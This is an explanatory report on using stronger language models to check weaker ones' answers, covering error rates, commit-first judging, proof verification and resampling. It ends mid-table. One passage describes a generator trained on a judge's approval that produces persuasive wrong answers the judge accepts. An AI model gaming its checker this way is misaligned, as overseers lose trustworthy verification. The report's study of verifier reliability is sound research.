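# Strong Language Models as Verifiers of Weaker Ones

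## What it means for a stronger model to verify a weaker one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce wrong answers that read as smoothly as right ones. A common remedy is to have a second model check the first one's work. Developers often use a more capable model to check the answers of a cheaper one.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, asked two models how many natural numbers below 1000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes have three divisors, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, answered 11. To verify the weaker model's answer, Qwen3-8B would receive it along with the question and judge, without an answer key, whether 10 is right. It would have to notice that 31 is missing,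 count the primes itself, or find some other sign of an error.

The generator (some papers say "solver") is the model whose answer is being checked. The verifier reads the question and the answer and judges the answer without an answer key. A reviewer also writes the final answer, keeping or correcting the first. Zhang and Shrestha gave Qwen3-8B the reviewer's role on the prime question. It wrote down the correct bound but copied the list that stops at 29 and returned 10, although it had found 11 on its own.

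"Weak" and "strong" refer to each model's accuracy on the task when it answers alone. Size is a poor guide to this accuracy, since both models above have about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet Qwen3-8B is 39.6 percentage points more accurate on Zhang and Shrestha's mathematics questions. This difference in accuracy is the capability gap, and it ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 points across the 48 pairs of models in their study. Which model is stronger can also change with the task, so Zhang and Shrestha ranked their 12 models separately for mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. A model tuned for programming may well be the stronger of a pair on code and the weaker on questions about law.

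### Counting verdicts

Suppose a weak generator answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and a verifier then accepts or rejects each answer. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Using only accepted answers therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 75%, an improvement that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*,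 call verifier gain. However, 52 questions are left without an accepted answer, including 4 that the generator answered correctly.

Precision depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. If *a* is the generator's accuracy, then

precision = *a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TNR)).

If the same verifier checks a generator that gets only 10 of 100 questions right, and still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, it accepts 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so precision drops to one third. In real pairs, both acceptance rates shift with the generator.

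The share of verdicts that are correct can also mislead. The verifier in the table is right 84 times out of 100, but a program that rejected everything would be right 60 times and would be useless. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 85% for the verifier in the table and 50% for the program that rejects everything.

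### What a check returns, and what people do with it

The simplest result of a check is a verdict. Many current verifiers write out their reasoning first and end with "correct" or "incorrect". A score carries more detail, because it lets a developer rank several answers to the same question. The checking model can also write a criticism that locates the error, or supply a corrected answer. On the prime question, the four results might look as follows.

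| Result of the check | Example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Incorrect" | Discard the answer and draw another; reward or penalise the weak model in training |
| Score | 0.1 out of 1 | Rank many samples and keep the best |
| Written criticism | "The list leaves out 31, and 31² is 961" | Send the answer back for revision |
| Corrected answer | "11" | Replace the weak model's answer; serve as an example in training |

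The strong model can also check the weak model's output in parts, either step by step or token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It keeps the parts it accepts and intervenes where it rejects one.

The strong model contributes more of the solution in each successive row of the table. A verdict of "incorrect" only rules out 10. The criticism in the third row nearly gives the answer away, and the correction in the last row states it. If accuracy then rises, some or all of the gain may come from answers the strong model would have given anyway, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. Someone who started with the weak model still gets better answers, but a single call to the strong model might have produced them at lower cost.

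### The teacher and the student

Researchers often describe a strong model and a weak one as teacher and student, terms that come from distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the student trains on text the teacher wrote. The student's errors then compound when it has to continue from its own writing, which drifts away from the teacher's. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student write the text and the teacher provide a signal on every token. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher, because a program or an answer key can score the finished attempt.

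Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to explain the choice. A novice can learn only from wins and losses, but each game gives just one result, which doesn't show which move mattered. A novice can also watch a grandmaster make excellent moves, but in positions that novices seldom reach. Or a coach can grade each of the novice's own moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant".

The comparison helps if we distinguish demonstrating from marking. A teacher who demonstrates gives the student answers, while one who only marks leaves the student to find them. A student who never writes 11 on the prime question will keep being marked wrong without learning the number. Detailed marking falls between the two. In on-policy distillation, the marks are based on the teacher's own scores for the possible next tokens, so they reveal much of what the teacher would have written.

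The picture is also inaccurate outside training. Rejecting a weak model's answer in ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can leave out 31 again the next time.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the hope for verification rests on the idea that checking takes less ability than solving. The standard example is factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on that difference. The general question of whether a fast way to check solutions always implies a fast way to find them is known in computer science as P versus NP.

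But factoring is an extreme case. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since anyone with an answer key can check a competition problem at a glance. People often call mathematics "verifiable" on the assumption that a key is available, but a verifier model does not have one.

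Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found that verification helped most on Sudoku, the logic puzzle 3SAT and mathematics problems. It helps more on Sudoku and 3SAT because the time needed to solve a puzzle can grow exponentially with its size, while the time needed to check a solution does not. They saw no such shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, and they argue that checking the answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

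Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor recall values with very little coverage, could recognise but not recall those with more, and could do both for those with plenty. So a verifier can recognise correct answers that it can't produce, at least for moderately well-known facts. But when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in training with a newer version, the small models produced the new answer and still accepted the old one. A verifier like this would have a good TPR but would also accept outdated answers.

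*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended math problems, also offers some support. Three models graded the steps of their own solutions, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the two percentages are not quite comparable. A model that guesses blindly will get many verdicts right because there are only two options, but it will almost never write a correct proof step. Davidson and colleagues define a measure that subtracts the score a verifier would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no".

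All of these arguments assume that the checker judges an answer without solving the problem, as someone does when testing a factorisation by multiplying the two numbers. But Zhou and colleagues read verifiers' written reasoning and found that the models tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the two solutions. A verifier whose own solution is wrong may then reject a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. For a model that checks this way, checking is about as hard as solving. A strong verifier also has its own answer by the time it judges the weak model's, which raises the question of what the weak model's answer adds.

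### Two opposite meanings of one phrase

"Weak-to-strong verification" can mean that a strong model checks a weak model's answers, or that a weak model checks a strong model's. The second meaning is closer to the usage of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which studies whether weak supervision can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger model. It is part of what safety researchers call scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) instead uses "weak" and "strong" to describe the checks themselves, where a weak check approximates one that takes more resources. Because the phrase is ambiguous, this report specifies who checks whom for each result below.

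### From trained verifiers to prompted judges

Sampling many outputs and ranking them is a method older than the current chatbots. Nichols and colleagues used it in 2020 for collaborative storytelling, with human preferences as the training signal. A year later, OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* set the pattern for reasoning tasks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, a set known as GSM8K that researchers still use. They trained a generator on the problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each one, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a separate verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. At test time the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

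With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues attributed part of the benefit to "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". Their labels were imperfect because a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning still counted as correct.

In most of these experiments, the generator and the verifier were the same size. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. This early result counted against using a large model to check a small one. But Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues and did little thorough checking, so the result may apply less to today's general models.

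Later researchers trained verifiers to judge the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the whole. *STEC* (2026) recounts that others then dropped the special training and prompted existing models to act as judges. They did so partly because a prompt is much cheaper than a labelled training set. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and G-Eval among the works that use prompted models this way. These deal with open-ended writing, where there may be no single correct answer and the judge stands in for human preference.

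Researchers soon used strong models as prompted judges on reasoning tasks too. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models of at most 13 billion parameters to revise their own solutions. The models improved notably when a GPT-4-based verifier decided which solutions needed revision, but the method was limited when the small model decided for itself. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues were calling it common practice to use strong, typically proprietary models as verifiers. Lu and colleagues chose general-purpose models so that every model could both solve and verify, which makes it possible to measure how well a verifier answers the same questions on its own.

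## How the verifier judges an answer, and which errors it catches

A prompted verifier is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. Many of the measurements below come from a study of 15 models by Zhou and colleagues, who gave each verifier the question and the complete response. They prompted it to look for mistakes, write an explanation and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect", but didn't specify how to look for mistakes. A model can solve the question itself and compare the two answers, or it can check whether each step of the response is correct.

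### Solving again, or inspecting the steps

When a verifier solves the problem itself and compares answers, its judgment is only as reliable as its own solution. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2 in 6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, checked the answer and correctly found that two of Bob's six balls would make the bags match, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the response.

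Inspection avoids this risk because the verifier doesn't need to produce its own answer. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to check things such as whether the algebra is valid, whether edge cases are handled and whether the conditions of any theorem are met, without solving the problem again except for a trivial local step. But a verifier that inspects an answer this way can miss an error when everything after it is consistent with it.

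Zhou and colleagues show this with a question about two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one more), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. GPT-4o, this time as the generator, forgot the second case but made no other mistake, and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this. When Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all of them up to get a probability of 1, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself in the process. It could therefore solve the problem, but it didn't do so when the response it was checking read smoothly.

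*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar failures in which the verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, did some reasoning of its own but still accepted a flawed proof. In one, it repeated the proof's invalid step and approved it. In the other, it supplied a justification that the proof lacked, then passed the proof as if it had included that justification.

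A correct verdict can also come from poor checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weaker models judging stronger ones, the reverse of the usual setup in this report. In that study, reviewers read the judges' explanations and marked 30–75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky", meaning the judge had not done the checking needed to justify them. The stronger judges derived or tested something independently in nearly every correct verdict. TNR counts lucky and justified rejections alike.

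In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the reference answer raised its balanced accuracy on 500 test pairs from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference. The same paper found that a reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. A verifier that solves the question itself writes its own reference, which can be wrong, so its gain should be smaller.

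### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, along with GPT-4o. All 15 served as both generators and verifiers. The questions, from 12 benchmarks, covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate across all models. For the verification tests, they drew eight of the 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible.

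TPR rose steadily in all three subjects as problems became easier, but TNR showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower TPR on hard problems to mistakes in the verifiers' own solutions. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations for its verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The remaining rejections had some other cause or involved a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

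The generator's ability affected TNR much more than TPR. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Strong generators tend to fail on harder questions, which alone could have produced such a gap, so Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. TPR was mostly above 0.7 and moved closer to 1 as generators improved.

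The 68% and 17% also come from different pairings of models. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than Qwen2.5-72B, whereas Qwen3-32B was better than Qwen2.5-72B at solving hard mathematics problems. So the 68% is roughly what a strong model achieves when it checks a weak one, while the 17% comes from a case closer to the reverse.

Weak models' errors may be easier to catch because more of them are visible on the surface. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradiction, a basic mistake in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and the lack of a final answer. The share of wrong answers with such an error fell as generators became more capable. This fits the example of the primes, where Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself and GPT-4o did not. However, this is a correlation across generators, and it doesn't establish that the surface errors led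 the verifiers to reject the answers.

A more capable verifier was generally a better one. Across all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the verifier's own success rate on the questions. But the value of extra ability varied with difficulty:

- On hard problems, it made little difference. Among mathematics problems that 20–30% of attempts solved, Qwen3-32B had a success rate of about 0.6 and Qwen2.5-72B of about 0.4, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7.
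- On problems of medium difficulty (40–50% solved), better solvers were reliably better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On the easiest problems, solving ability stopped telling verifiers apart. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues put this down to other skills, such as noticing a subtle error in a strong model's work.

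Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can also produce long reasoning before they answer. In this mode, their TPR was still higher on easier problems, and now their TNR was too. The longer reasoning thus helped them find errors in easier problems, but their TNR still fell as the generator became stronger. The main trends also held for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and for a different prompt that told the verifier to solve the question first.

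### When a good explanation makes errors harder to find

If strong models make fewer surface errors, their explanations may be less useful for finding the errors that remain. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how useful explanations are for this purpose, a property they call error verifiability. Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each judged an answer twice, once with only the question and answer but some room to reason, and once with the generator's explanation but no room to reason.

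The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the rater's judgement of the bare answer was correct. They then calculated the rater's accuracy with the explanation in each group and averaged the four:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Here v_FP is the accuracy on wrong answers that the rater had at first accepted, and v_TN is the accuracy on wrong answers that it had at first rejected. Likewise, v_FN and v_TP are the accuracies on correct answers that it had rejected and accepted, respectively. A rater that accepts everything scores 0 on v_FP and v_TN and 1 on v_FN and v_TP, so its v_bal is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A model therefore can't score well merely because its answers are usually right.

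The results for five of the seven models on two mathematics benchmarks were:

| Generator | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |

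The most accurate models mostly ranked near the bottom on v_bal, mainly because of their scores on wrong answers. When raters had accepted a wrong GSM8K answer from Llama-3.1-8B, reading the model's explanation led them to reject the answer 60% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Exceptions include Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest v_bal of the seven models on MATH500, and Qwen3, which had the highest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

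One reason for caution is that accurate models make few errors to study. Qwen3 got only 2% of its MATH500 answers wrong, probably on the hardest questions. Grouping answers by the rater's first judgement only partly accounts for this. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, which gives better evidence that strong models' errors are harder to find than weaker models' errors on the same questions.

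Zhu and colleagues also followed single models through training. When the developers of Tulu3.1-8B moved from imitation of example answers to preference optimisation, which trains a model to give responses that people or other models prefer, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% to 82.2% and its v_FP fell from 0.717 to 0.602. They suspect that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues that they are wrong. Again, the remaining errors may also have been harder ones.

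People didn't benefit from the explanations either. In a small test with 40 competition problems, 19 undergraduates judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the explanations and 80.9% with them. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style did not help consistently, and on GSM8K it lowered v_bal for all three models tested. Adding new information did help. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the response with alternative solutions and mark where they differed, and v_bal rose in every case.

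### Why comparing can be worse than guessing

On the hardest reasoning questions in Zhou and colleagues' study, verifiers had a balanced accuracy below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to verifiers solving the question themselves and comparing their answer with the one given when the question has few options.

Suppose a question has *k* options and the verifier picks the right one with probability *s*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other *k* − 1 options. It accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It then accepts a correct answer whenever it has solved the question, and accepts a wrong one only when it has made the same mistake:

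TPR = *s*

TNR = 1 − (1 − *s*) / (*k* − 1)

If there are three options and the verifier never solves the question, it rejects every correct answer, so TPR is 0. It accepts half of the wrong answers, because there are only two wrong options to choose from, so TNR is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.25. In general, balanced accuracy falls below 0.5 exactly when *s* is less than 1/*k*, that is, when the verifier does worse on the question than random guessing.

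A question with a tempting wrong option can lead the verifier to reject a correct answer. One item in the study states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether "Platypuses are reptiles" follows, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain". The correct answer is "Uncertain", because the premises don't rule out an animal being both. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, relied on the common knowledge that mammals aren't reptiles, chose "No", and rejected Llama's answer.

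Balanced accuracy falls less when questions have more options. Under the same assumptions, a verifier that never solves a ten-option question still has a balanced accuracy of 0.44. In open-ended mathematics, independent wrong answers rarely match, so TNR should be close to 1 and balanced accuracy should be about 0.5 or higher. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, which would lower TNR below what independence predicts.

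But the formula doesn't fit the mathematics results. A verifier that solved each problem independently and compared answers would almost never accept a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. Shared mistakes could explain some of that, but the prime question suggests that the verifier also doesn't solve the problem independently once it has read another model's solution.

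### Committing to an answer first

A judge can avoid being influenced by the candidate answer if it settles on its own answer before using the candidate. In this method, called commit-first judging, the judge solves the question, writes its answer in a form that a program can read, and accepts the candidate answer only if the two match.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026), who is not the lead author of the 15-model study, compared two judging procedures using small Qwen3 models on GSM8K. The wrong answers came from a model trained on a judge's approval, so they were unusually persuasive. When told to work out the problem again with the candidate answer in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. This improvement did not depend on hiding the candidate answer, which could stay visible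 throughout.

The method has a simple upper limit on errors. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it arrives at that same wrong answer, and this can't happen more often than the judge is wrong:

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

The judge's accuracy here was about 93%, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7% if it solved the questions independently. The actual rate was 71.9%, more than ten times that limit, so the judge's solution must have depended on the answer it had read. The same test works for any judge that is supposed to solve questions independently, because it needs only the judge's accuracy and false positive rate.

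However, a judge that accepts only answers that match its own also rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong, so its TPR can't exceed its own accuracy by much, if at all. When a strong model checks a weak one this way, agreement between them is useful evidence that the answer is right, but the strong model rejects any correct answer that only the weak model found.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows what happens when the judge's own answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The two highest-scoring solutions after each round became the starting point for the next, until there were 96 solutions. Scores combined the judge's opinion with the results of visible tests, and separate hidden tests measured whether the code worked.

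In one task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of the 96 solutions in one run and 93 in another received high scores but failed the hidden tests. They merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge, Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, that solution was correct, and no solution in either run received a high score but failed the hidden tests.

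In another task, the program had to read durations. The judge's committed solution was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. Commit-first judging raised the number of highly scored failures from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct code from the start, so the judge had no errors to catch.

Gozel then asked the judges to solve the tasks themselves, three times each. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times. Haiku 4.5 was also the better judge on that task under the ordinary prompt, where only 4 of the 96 solutions were failures that it scored highly. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the trial runs cost only pennies and correctly indicated where committing first would help.

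The method seems to be rare in ordinary software. Gozel examined the default judging prompts of eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 where the method could apply, but none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer already shown, which is close to the version that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in Chenyu Zhou's test.

### Proofs and programs: the 2026 tests

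A proof has no final answer to compare, and two valid proofs can look completely different, so the verifier has to inspect the argument. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on this task in July 2026, using 888 proofs that other models had written and mathematicians had graded. It also tested the models on writing their own proofs for 200 undergraduate problems.

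| Verifier | Own proofs correct | TPR | TNR | TNR if the reasons must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover in the table but accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them but rejected about one valid proof in five, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. The last column corrects the usual TNR by counting a rejection only if the verifier's explanation agrees with the experts about what went wrong. By this standard, even the best models caught little more than half of the invalid proofs.

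Kong and colleagues compared proving with verifying more directly on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Across 11 models and settings, the better provers tended to have a higher TNR (a rank correlation of 0.784, where 1 would mean exactly the same order) and a lower TPR. They were thus more likely to find a real error, but also somewhat more likely to reject a sound proof. Models that rarely made a certain kind of error did not always spot it when verifying. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, but as a verifier it passed 25 proofs with errors of that kind.

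These figures probably understate how well the same models would check a weak generator, because the proofs came from leading models and Kong and colleagues had removed those that were easy to judge. Naik and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that were not filtered this way and measured a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. Its TPR and TNR in the table give 71.5%. The prompts and the amount of reasoning also differed, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap.

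Naik and colleagues found that the verifiers differed less in performance than their sizes would suggest. The weakest, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 76.6%. Small models accepted flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but both groups rejected valid proofs at almost the same rate. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

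The verifier's accuracy depended heavily on its prompt. A prompt that required strict step-by-step grading cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3 points, mainly because it led the model to reject valid proofs. The researchers also found 12 prompts that together let gpt-oss-120b identify 137 of 140 errors. Because the model often repairs proofs without saying so, one of these prompts tells it to fix the proof and then reject it if the fix was substantial. On their own, such prompts also reject many valid proofs, so the final method runs eight different prompts in 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

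Programs are a similar case, since many different programs can be correct. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested verifiers on 206 short Python programs, half of them with bugs. A frontier model that judged the programs by reading them was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that had to back each verdict with a machine-checked proof gave verdicts on only 128 of the programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right.

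Checking a suspected error is easier than finding one, because the verifier only has to look at one place instead of searching the whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. The model's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random invalid solution as more suspect than a random valid one, was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors.

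One method splits verification into two steps. A model first goes through the solution at several levels of detail and proposes possible errors. A model given a second prompt then judges whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The researchers compared methods on 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with each method rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. Repeated voting on whole solutions rejected 38.4% of invalid ones. The two-step method rejected 70.4%, and 89.6% after the researchers trained the model that checks the suspected errors.

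These differences matter most when correct solutions are rare. If one solution in ten is valid and the verifier keeps 95% of the valid ones, an expert must read about 6.8 accepted solutions for each valid one at the first TNR, 3.8 at the second and 2.0 at the third. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose verifiers too weak to solve many of these problems reliably, so the gain did not depend on the verifier already knowing the answers.

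## Choosing among the weak model's samples

A language model can give different answers to the same question because each run involves some random choices. A weak model may therefore write a correct answer among several wrong ones, and a strong model can help pick it out. The strong model contributes only verdicts or scores, so the final answer still comes from the weak model.

### Three procedures

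The most direct procedure is to resample until the verifier accepts, which researchers call rejection sampling:

1. The weak model answers the question once.
2. The strong model accepts or rejects the answer.
3. After an acceptance, the system returns the answer and stops. After a rejection, it goes back to step 1.
4. If a set number of attempts all fail, the system gives up and returns either nothing or some fallback. Lu and colleagues, for example, allowed ten attempts and then kept the last one.

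A second procedure filters a fixed pool of answers. The weak model writes N answers, the strong model judges each one as the verifier, and the system picks one at random from those the verifier accepted. Zhou and colleagues used pools of 64. When the verifier rejected a whole pool, they scored the question as if they had picked at random from all 64 answers.

The third procedure, best-of-N, needs scores instead of verdicts. The verifier scores all N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one, as in the 2021 experiments of Cobbe and colleagues. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) traces the idea back to 2005.

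If the verifier accepts any answers, taking the first accepted one (resampling) is as accurate as picking a random accepted one from a pool (filtering), because the samples are independent. Filtering is easier to run in parallel, but resampling avoids generating unneeded samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated both on programming problems and found that stopping at the first acceptance saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

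### How accurate an accepted answer is

The precision formula given earlier applies here, with *a* as the weak model's chance of answering a given question correctly on one attempt. It divides the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, *a* × TPR, by the chance that it is accepted at all, *s*:

*s* = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TNR)

On average, resampling takes 1/*s* attempts to reach an acceptance. If the system stops after N attempts and returns nothing when all of them fail, Iyengar shows that its chance of returning a correct answer is

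precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

This rises towards the precision as N grows but never exceeds it. On a given question, resampling can therefore add at most the verifier gain, which is precision minus *a*.

The table shows two cases. Zhou and colleagues measured the TNRs when Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B (0.68) and Qwen3-32B (0.17). The accuracies and TPRs are made up.

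| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (*a*) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| TNR | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Correct and accepted | 0.360 | 0.760 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| Attempts per acceptance | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Verifier gain | 25 points | 2 points |

The strong generator gains less partly because it makes fewer errors for a verifier to remove. If the verifier had caught 68% of the strong generator's errors, as it did with the weak generator's, precision would have been 0.92, a gain of 12 points. The other 10 points of the difference in gains are lost because the verifier misses a larger share of the strong generator's errors.

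*Odds Law* (2026) gives a version of the formula that is easier to work out mentally, in which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR). For the weak generator, the factor is 2.8, so odds of 2 to 3 become nearly 2 to 1. For the strong generator, it is only 1.14, close to the factor of 1 that a coin toss would give.

Lu and colleagues tested how well verifier gain predicts the results of actual resampling, using 144 pairs of solver and verifier. The predicted and measured gains correlated, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. The formula is therefore useful for comparing pairs, but it could still overstate the gain for all of them.

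### Questions the weak model never gets right

The formula applies to a single question, but a weak model's chance of success varies between questions. Suppose the weak generator in the table solves half of the questions 80% of the time and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is still 0.40. Suppose also that the verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68 on every question.

On the solvable half, precision is 0.72 / 0.784, or 0.92. On the other half, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong. If the system resamples each question until the verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy is 0.46, the average of 0.92 and 0. The verifier adds 6 points, while the formula with *a* = 0.40 predicts 25.

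| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are correct | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
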